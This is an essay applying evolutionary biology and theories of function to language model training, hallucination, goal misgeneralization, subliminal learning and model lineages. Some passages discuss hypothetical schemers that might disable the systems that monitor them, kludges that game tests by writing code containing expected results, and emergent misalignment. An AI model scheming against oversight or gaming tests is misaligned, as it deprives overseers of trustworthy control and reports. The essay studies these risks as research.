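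Software can evolve in the full Darwinian sense, and researchers sometimes train networks that way. In *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* (2026), the training software makes two altered copies of a network by adding random amounts to every connection weight in one copy and subtracting the same amounts in the other. It runs all three networks on 100 symbols, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process until that network is accurate enough. The three networks are a tiny population with variation and selection, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights that has no competitors.

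The likeness between the equations supports some general expectations about evolution and training. Both processes follow the slope at the present moment and can't plan ahead. Unless random fluctuations dislodge them, both can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though something much better lies further away. But the likeness gives no reason to expect a training run to show effects that depend on a population, such as competition between relatives or one species splitting into two. It also doesn't show whether training is more like evolution or a lifetime, because any process that improves something in small steps has a slope to follow, and a brain may well learn that way too.

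Dalla Riva treats training and evolution separately. His results on training concern the best encoding that one model could reach. For competition between models, he adds explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. The same division suits Tinbergen's questions. Changes to one set of weights during training belong under development, even though training also does some of what evolution does for animals. Descent from one model to another belongs under history.

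### Humans, offspring and misaligned goals

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success at passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Selection favored this in our ancestors for millions of years, yet hardly anyone today tries to maximize it. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Nate Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they kept those desires and invented condoms. Soares expects a similar outcome with AI. Training on an objective may give a model other desires that led to good scores in training, and the model may pursue them even when they conflict with the objective once it has more options.

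Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, adds a reason why abilities should survive such a change better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a model with the wrong goal may behave well on every training example, and then training would not correct the goal.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that humans can't have betrayed evolution's purpose, because evolution is not a person and never wanted anything. But it accepts that the argument can be made without a purpose, by treating fitness as the equivalent of the loss function. Humans don't want to maximize their fitness, so, according to the argument, AI systems won't want to minimize their loss.

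Pope's objection is more serious. The human case would resemble a model that leaves training and meets new situations only if the same individuals learned in one environment and then moved to another. But people alive today learned in the modern world. A child who loves video games, for example, grew up with them. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. We should therefore expect the two groups to want different things, and this difference is not evidence that one trained system will change its behavior when its inputs change.

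This seems right about what people learn, but less so about what they inherit. Selection gave humans a taste for sugar when sweet food was mostly fruit and honey, and the same taste now leads people to buy ice cream. Newly hatched sea turtles, which have had no time to learn, crawl toward the brightest horizon. On a natural beach that is the sea, but artificial lights now lead some of them inland. In such cases, selection shaped a behavior in one environment and the behavior now occurs in another, much as a model's behavior does after release. If Zador is right that most animal behavior is innate, there should be many such cases.

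The objection is also less reassuring than it may seem. If brains with the same design develop very different desires from different experiences, then a model's goals may depend heavily on details of its training data, which developers change with every new model.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training, but he thinks a version of the worry still applies without it. He imagines a designer called Ev who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. Ev gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She saw them do well in tests in the Africa of that time, then left. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking birth control and exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. Byrnes thinks people would bid their life savings to become sperm donors if passing on their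 genes were what they wanted, but nobody does. Ev corresponds to a programmer who writes a reward function, and human learning corresponds to training, which is the analogy Byrnes prefers. The story illustrates how a designer can choose every drive with care and still be surprised by what the learners want once they have invented new options.

One good reply is that Ev went away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their models, test them and intervene. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important. Another good reply, which he credits to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, is that humans haven't done so badly by Ev's standard. Birth rates in most countries are well below the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to replace the population, but humans are not extinct, and most of them still want children. Byrnes answers that nobody can say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is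 fictional. He does think that she would be surprised and that programmers' own systems may surprise them in the same way. His answer leaves open whether those surprises would be bad.

The human case therefore shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want something else. It is limited evidence about language models because it is a single case, and evolution differed from training in the ways Pope describes. We can't infer from it how often models will depart from their objective, or how far.

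Part of the worry follows from the training loss alone. Dalla Riva proves that, for a given encoding,

lowest possible loss = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merged states.

If a model merges two equally common states of the world, and a certain text always continues with one word in the first state and a different word in the second, the best the model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5. This adds about 0.69 to the loss on that text. If the training text never distinguishes the two states, merging them doesn't raise the loss. A model can then reach the lowest possible training loss and still make mistakes after release, when the difference begins to matter. Dalla Riva checked his results with a very small transformer trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the "states" were languages. The theorem is about what a model can tell apart,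 not about its goals, but it resembles Yudkowsky's argument in that training can't correct a difference that never affects the loss.

Experiments on AI models are better evidence about their goals than any comparison with humans. In emergent misalignment, for example, behavior spread far beyond the training data, and nobody could have predicted from people's use of condoms which models and which kinds of bad data would produce it.

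## Function: what the behavior is for

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. They don't help the person asking, but the question of what a behavior is for has at least four meanings, and under some of them a wrong birthday can have a function.

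### Four meanings of "function"

Some people use "function" to mean a behavior's effect on the training objective, and would ask whether giving a date leads to a lower loss or a higher reward than admitting ignorance. Others mean the designers' purpose. The developers presumably wanted correct answers, so an invented date defeats their purpose. "Function" can also mean the effect that keeps a model in use, which is close to the definition Rahwan and colleagues gave in 2019. A model that always answers might attract more customers than one that often declines.

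Philosophers have developed a more general meaning of "function", the effect for which something was selected. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only pumping is the heart's function. Christopher Boorse objected that this definition counts too many effects as functions. If a hose leaks gas that knocks out anyone who comes to repair the hose, the leak is still there because it knocks people out, but knocking people out isn't its function.

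Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory avoids this problem by basing function on ancestry. On her account, a heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, which helped animals survive and have offspring with similar hearts. The leak in the hose has no such ancestors. Her theory also explains how a thing can fail at its function, since a diseased heart that can't pump still descends from hearts that did.

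The theory needs some adjustment to fit a model, because training doesn't breed networks from parents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses a version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which learning from feedback can also give a behavior a function. One of Shea's examples is a frog that snaps its tongue at small black flying things. Frogs kept this habit because the things were usually flies, which are food. The snap is therefore for catching food, and a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

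Williams concludes that different stages of training give a model different tasks. Pre-training favors probable text, whether or not it is true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote "Warsaw". A model with only pre-training would succeed at its task by writing "Warsaw" too. Fine-tuning on human ratings can make truth part of the task, because raters mark down an answer for being false. This seems right as long as the raters can tell which answers are false. If they can't, training favors answers that look true to them.

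Training often selects a behavior for its effect on the objective, but disabling the behavior in the finished model isn't enough to establish this. Researchers would also have to find out what the behavior did at earlier checkpoints.

None of these four meanings refers to a goal inside the model. The frog's snap is for catching food even if nothing in the frog's brain distinguishes food from other small dark objects. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes two ways researchers decide whether an AI system has goals. Some attribute a goal whenever doing so helps them explain and predict what the system does. Others look for an internal state that corresponds to the goal. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Both approaches are about what the system is like now, so a represented goal belongs under mechanism. A model could invent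 a birthday because guessing scored well in training, without representing any aim to score well.

### Predicting errors from the training task

A good account of function should predict behavior that nobody has looked for yet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, so we would expect them to have good spatial memory. They do perform better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

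By the same reasoning, McCoy and colleagues expected a model trained to predict internet text to do better when the correct answer is more probable. Their counting test, described earlier, was one check of this prediction.

Another test uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A model that decodes a message has to find the most probable answer given the coded input. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to a product:

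P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

P(input | answer) measures how well the answer fits the coded letters, and P(answer) is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, so P(answer) wouldn't matter. But a network never gives wrong answers a fit of exactly zero. Suppose the letters favor "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to complete "Are they now building a bridge of their". Then "own" is 50 times as likely overall. In one test, the correct answer was this sentence ending in "owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own". The formula describes the problem that training prepared the model to solve, but doesn't specify how the model solves it. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network calculates the two quantities separately.

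With a shift of 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a scrambled string of unlikely words. Accuracy also depended on how common the shift was. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is no harder than a shift of 3 but much rarer in web text. With an uncommon shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced an unrelated famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be".

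The explanation also predicts that GPT-4 should do about equally well on two versions of a task that are equally common in web text. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common there, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%). In contrast, it sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but managed only 32% in reverse order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often. One result fits the explanation less well, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, the most common shift in the web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mixture of documents.

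These tests used models from 2023. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, expected o1 to do better on such tasks but still show some effects of predicting text, since its training probably included a great deal of text prediction too. Their results matched both expectations. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable ones.

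The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". o1 also used different numbers of reasoning tokens on some tasks where its accuracy was similar. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

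There is less evidence about later reasoning models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but frequently questioned its answer because it "does not make sense in English". The same model failed to encode a message. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that a method for writing better prompts helped more on the less common shifts, so those probably still had more room for improvement. The newest models may decode such messages almost perfectly. The pattern might then still appear in how much reasoning they need, as it did with o1's acronyms.

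The training task can't explain every preference of this kind. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave random letters to three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more likely than any other, but every model favored some, and the favorites differed between models. Since all three had learned to predict text, the differences must come from something else, such as the details of their data or design.

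A reward can also move a model away from what it learned from prediction. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes tests in which a key usually works, but sometimes the rule changes and a hammer is the right tool. If the rule changes 5% of the time, the chance that it has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. (Bayes' rule gives these values if, for example, the key normally fails one time in five and always fails after a change.) Models with only pre-training gave the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two, which is almost ideal for prediction.

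A model earns the most reward, though, by always choosing the likelier tool, which is the key after one failure and the hammer after two. After reinforcement learning, the models had moved toward these choices, giving the hammer a probability of 10% after one failure and 77% after two. Splitting probability between the tools had helped the models predict text but now reduced their reward, as we would expect if the two objectives favor different behavior.

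### Why training can favor a wrong answer

Pre-training can lead a model to state wrong birthdays even if every birthday in the training text is correct. Suppose a document gives a person's birthday after the words "birthday is on", which are always followed by a date. A model that has never seen this person's birthday gets its lowest average loss, about 5.9, by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it instead gave half its probability to saying it doesn't know, its loss would rise to about 6.6. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the model to name a date, even though a date picked with these probabilities is wrong more than 99% of the time.

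Kalai had already made part of this argument with Santosh Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper makes the argument more general by comparing two tasks. One is to write valid statements, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, when half the statements are valid and the rest are random errors. Leaving out some correction terms that are often small, the result is

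share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of errors in its judgments.

If judging the statements by a model's probabilities would get 10% of them wrong, at least about 20% of what the model writes should be wrong. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate can also be estimated from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20%, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

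This doesn't explain why hallucinations survive later training, which could in principle teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, Model A answers "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 60 right. Model B scores 760 points and Model A scores 700, even though Model B also gives 240 false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (programming).

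Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors instead. If a test is to reward only answers in which the model's confidence is above some threshold t, the penalty for an error should be t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t. The table shows how the penalty changes the value of an uncertain guess and of a fairly confident answer:

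| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 20% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 3, Model A would still score 700, and Model B would fall to 40. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala suggested that the threshold could change with context. A medical question might call for a higher threshold than a pub quiz.

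The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's score on most tests, but not that models guess for this reason. A benchmark score can affect a model only if developers use it to choose between versions or train the model with a similar reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. That preference could also encourage guessing, even if no benchmark existed.

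A better test is to change the reward and see whether the guessing changes. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier projects that trained models with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for errors. One of them, TruthRL, used a penalty of 1, so answering should have a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 50% confidence. The paper's own method lets people choose the confidence target, and the paper reports fine control over when the trained model answers. This supports the view that guessing depends on the reward, although it doesn't show which reward led to guessing in commercial models.

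Announcing a penalty in the prompt has much less effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models that they would lose 25 points for a wrong answer to a medical question, so answering would raise their expected score only above 96% confidence. The models hardly ever changed their behavior, and between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. Even at 6%, a model can average at most 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points, while never answering would score 0. On the harder questions in GPQA, some models responded to penalties, and GPT-4o abstained about 21% of the time when the penalty for an error was 100 points.

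So guessing looks more like a habit from training than a decision based on how answers are scored. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that wrongly assigned 99% confidence to every answer would also keep answering.

Studying the mechanism can show how a model decides when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the rescaled probability that GPT-4o gave to its answers predicted both how often it was wrong and when it would abstain. It abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%. This threshold would maximize the score on a test that deducted about 3.3 points for each error. But we can't tell from the threshold alone which training, if any, selected it.

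### When several goals fit the same reward

We can't always predict what a model will do in new situations from what training rewarded. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but seems to use them for the wrong goal.

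On Wright's or Shea's account, running right had the function of reaching the coin, since training reinforced it for that effect. But predictions of the agent's behavior based on this function would have been wrong. As in Yudkowsky's argument, training couldn't correct the wrong goal, because running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. Like the frog that snaps at something inedible, the agent behaved in a way that failed to serve the behavior's function, but the agent's mistake surprised people who had expected it to pursue the coin.

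Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research apply similar reasoning to the motives of more capable systems. Their behavioral selection model (December 2025) asks which patterns inside an AI system would lead to actions that make training keep those same patterns. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three possibilities:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or the influence that comes from being selected, for its own sake.
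- A schemer wants to be selected because this will help it pursue some other long-term goal.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users or writing code that contains the expected test results.

In the model's idealized version of training, all three behave the same way, because each does whatever earns the most reward. After release, they could behave very differently. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training. A developer who sees an AI system cheat on a programming test therefore knows that cheating was rewarding, but not whether the system wants reward in general.

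The follow-up says that the selection model leaves out important influences. The biggest may be reflection, since an AI system that thinks about its own aims could change them. The follow-up also predicts that future systems will influence one another's motives after release, much as culture shapes people's motives. Real training falls short of the ideal in which every motive leads to the best possible behavior. A fitness-seeker and a kludge might therefore make different mistakes, which could help researchers tell them apart. Developers can also change the training, for example by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels, but this only separates the motives that somebody has thought to test.

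Predictions from reward can also fail because a model never tries the behavior that would earn the most. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, some models seldom switched to the hammer before reinforcement learning. Training mostly rewarded them for using the key, which usually worked, and cut their already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

### Behaviors that aren't for anything

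In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Their main example was St. Mark's Basilica in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Putting a dome on round arches always creates such spaces, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists tended to invent another instead of considering that the trait might be a by-product.

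McCoy and colleagues cite this essay and don't expect the training task to explain everything about a model. One of their cipher results looks like a by-product. The correct answer was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", but GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". The instructions had mentioned decoding and ciphers, which led GPT-4 to use related words in its answer. As with the loop of ampersands, the general habit of drawing on earlier text has a function, but this error probably doesn't.

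A by-product can also gain a function later, as the spaces in St. Mark's did when they were used for mosaics. The wrong birthdays may be an example. After pre-training, they are a side effect of giving some probability to every plausible date. If later training rewards guessing, the model keeps guessing because of that reward, and guessing then has a function. Those who call hallucination a by-product and those who say it raises test scores may both be right, because they are describing different stages.

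To show that a behavior has no function, researchers would have to rule out each of the four meanings of function separately. To rule out a contribution to the training objective, they could suppress the behavior in checkpoints, including the ones where it first appeared, and check that the loss or reward gets no worse. They would have to do this on the kinds of text where the behavior occurs, because a behavior that saves 2 units of loss on one token in a million changes the average loss by only 0.000002, which is easy to miss. They would also have to check for backup components like the ones in GPT-2 small, which can hide another component's contribution.

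To rule out selection, researchers could repeat the training so that the behavior brings no advantage. If it appears just as often, training can produce it without selecting for its effects. The case for a by-product would be stronger if researchers also identified the trait that produces the behavior as a side effect. If GPT-4's leaked words are a side effect of using the prompt to predict text, weakening that ability during training should reduce the leaks. Failing to think of a use for the leaks does not show that they are a by-product.

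The designers' purpose for a behavior is easier to check than its role in keeping the model in use, since developers can say what they wanted and their records may show it. Ruling out that role would require evidence that the behavior made no difference to which models people kept. A harmful behavior without that role can still be common if people keep the model for its other abilities.

The malicious answers that GPT-4o gave after fine-tuning on insecure code have almost no function. The fine-tuning data was all about code, so the model's answers to other questions never affected the loss, and this training can't have selected them for their effects. The researchers didn't intend to produce them, and few customers would want them. But the fine-tuning may have strengthened something that previously had a function. If GPT-4o learned to imitate villains in pre-training, it did so because villains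 appear in stories and imitating them made the next words easier to predict.

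## History: what models inherit from earlier models

Unlike a gull, which inherits its genes from two parents, a language model can inherit a behavior from earlier models by several routes, most of which don't involve copying anything from inside those models.

Models inherit most directly from earlier models when developers copy the weights. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts with everything that model learned, useful or not, and changes only part of it. Developers also make quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and merges, which combine the weights of two or more models.

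In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the text the teacher generates or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Developers often use distillation to make a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one.

Replies from earlier models also end up on web pages and in fine-tuning data, as do news stories, jokes and complaints about those models. A developer who collects this text may not intend to imitate any particular model.

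Finally, developers reuse network layouts, tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens) and training recipes. None of these contains a learned behavior, but they can lead the same behaviors to develop again. For example, if a tokenizer turns a whole word into one token, the network never receives the word's letters, so models that share the tokenizer may make similar spelling mistakes. This is an example of the path dependence that Rahwan and colleagues described.

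Researchers can check whether a parent model already had a behavior by running it on the same prompts as its child, but this doesn't show how the child inherited the behavior. To find that out, they have to block one route of inheritance at a time, for instance by retraining the child without the teacher model's outputs.

### Reconstructing a lineage

The easiest way to find a model's parent is to look it up. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, developers can tag a fine-tuned model with the name of the model it came from. But many models have no such tag, and records can be wrong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that some models in the PolyPythias collection had not used different seeds for their random starting weights, although they were supposed to.

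When two models' weights are public, comparing them is a good way to check whether one model was fine-tuned from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the fine-tuned model's weights nearly match the original's, whereas the weights of two networks that started from separate random values do not.

Outsiders can usually see only the outputs of closed models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) builds family trees of models from their outputs, using methods from population genetics. It treats a prompt as a gene and the model's continuation as an allele, one of the variants a gene can have. A model corresponds to a population because it produces different continuations with different frequencies.

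The prompts came from collections of math and code, with each line cut off between the 20th and 100th character. Models had to continue them in different ways, so "May the force be with" would be useless, since every model continues it with "you". The recommended setting is 128 prompts with 32 samples of each, or 4,096 short queries per model. Because models divide words into tokens differently, the method compares only the first four characters of each continuation.

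The similarity between two models is

similarity = Σp₁p₂ / √(Σp₁² × Σp₂²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two models' samples that begin with a given four characters after a given prompt, and Σ adds over all beginnings and prompts. The distance is then

distance = −log(similarity).

Suppose there is only one prompt. One model continues it with "plus" 75% of the time and "less" 25% of the time, and another does the reverse. Their similarity is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and their distance is about 0.51. Two models with identical frequencies have a distance of 0.

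The last step is to turn the distances into a tree. A standard method, neighbor joining, finds two models that are close to each other compared with their distances from the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats until everything is connected.

Yax and colleagues tested the method on the Mistral family, whose developers had disclosed how the models were descended from one another. With the math prompts, they recovered the correct tree for five models. A tree of this kind with five models at the ends of its branches can be arranged in 105 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, though the test is small. With the code prompts, they got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

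Yax and colleagues then compared 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly grouped with their own families. But the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, which come from different organizations, were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models all learned from versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. A short distance between models can therefore reflect convergence instead of descent, and the tree doesn't distinguish the two.

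The method also assumes that common ancestors are extinct, which is usually a safe assumption in biology. But the comparison included Mistral 7B and two models derived from it, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha. The software put all three at the ends of branches, as though Mistral 7B shared an ancestor with the other two instead of being their parent.

### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the tags on Hugging Face to map the relationships among 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, though only two of its 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

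Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, short records of details such as a model's task, languages and license. They repeated the analysis with model cards, the pages where developers describe their models, but did not compare how the models behave.

Models from the same family had more similar records than random pairs, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would make each child resemble its parent more than its sibling. If each child differed from its parent in a random 10% of its traits, it would match the parent on 90% of them but its sibling on only about 81%, because the sibling could have changed too.

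The siblings were more alike because they tended to change in the same direction. For example, base models often list many languages, but their descendants tend to list only English. A child's license differed from its parent's about 15% of the time, usually in favor of a more permissive one, even where this might breach the parent's terms. Children's model cards were about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

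These results are better evidence about developers than about inherited behavior. Two siblings may have similar records because their developers used the same fine-tuning software, which filled in the same template. If a developer lists a French-speaking model's language as English, the model can still speak French. Finding out whether siblings also behave more like each other than like their parent would require comparing the models' outputs, as Yax and colleagues did.

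### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the teacher's outputs seem unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher that preferred owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models and several animals. For example, they instructed the teacher to love cats, then had it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything else and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers without the instruction about cats. They then asked the student 50 questions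 such as "What is your favorite animal?", sampling 100 answers to each.

When the preferred animal was the wolf, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the original model's answers and in up to 50.4% of the student's. With dolphins there was no effect. The results also depended heavily on details of the method. Like Cloud and colleagues in their tests on open models, Nief and colleagues kept the existing weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Transfer was strongest with adapters of intermediate capacity and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network instead.

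The rate also depended on the model's opening instruction. The 50.4% came from a model trained and tested with an instruction that identified it as Qwen. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the rate was 12.9%. When they trained and tested the model with an instruction that called it ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9%. A preference can therefore appear rarely in one test and almost always in another, like the misalignment that appeared only when a prompt mentioned fishing.

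Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through code and written reasoning, as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, and there was no clear effect for owls. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer in models that take images as input.

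### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. The main idea is easiest to see for one output and one small training step. Suppose the teacher has taken a small step toward some trait, which changed its weights by Δ. On an unrelated input, its output then changes by about

J · Δ,

where J lists how much the output rises when each weight rises slightly, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.

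The student is still at the starting weights. If it takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction (J · Δ)J. To check whether this agrees with the teacher's step, we multiply the two:

(J · Δ)J · Δ = (J · Δ)².

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's.

For example, suppose the teacher's training raised two weights by 1 and 2 units. Raising the first weight by 1 unit raises some unrelated output by 1, and raising the second by 1 unit lowers it by 1, so the teacher's output falls by 1. To match that output, the student lowers its first weight and raises its second by equal amounts, say 1 unit each. The student's first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overall agreement between their weight changes is still positive, at (1 × −1) + (2 × 1)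 = 1.

The teacher's step reduced its loss on the trait, so a student's step that agrees with it tends to reduce the same loss. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and most of the gap between the two outputs is unrelated to Δ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. Kitkana and Arora trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared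 with about 10% by chance, although it was never trained on images of digits.

The student's steps agreed only slightly with the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive in 78% of the steps, and this slight agreement was enough for the student to learn to recognize digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned to match the extra outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence for the theorem's explanation, at least in a small network. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran a similar digit test and found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point, as we would expect from a theorem about small steps.

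In language models, the trait seems to pass mainly through one direction in the activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. The finding helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, pushing the original model's activations in the teacher's direction never made it express the preference, and students didn't acquire the preference from the numbers either.

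### Does the student need the same starting model?

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer failed between models that had started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. On this account, the link between a preference and the numbers it produces is essentially arbitrary, so only a student with the same links can recover the preference.

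Tang and colleagues found exceptions. They ran thousands of trials with small Pythia and OLMo models and compared each student with control students, which had learned from the numbers of a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often students beat every control, and by how much their probability of naming the animal typically rose when they did:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in those students (percentage points) |
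|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even in the last rows, far more students beat the controls than expected by chance. Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one.

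Part of the explanation may be that the numbers carry a simpler signal than researchers had assumed. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred with the same frequencies. This produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier tests on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so what carries the signal may differ between models.

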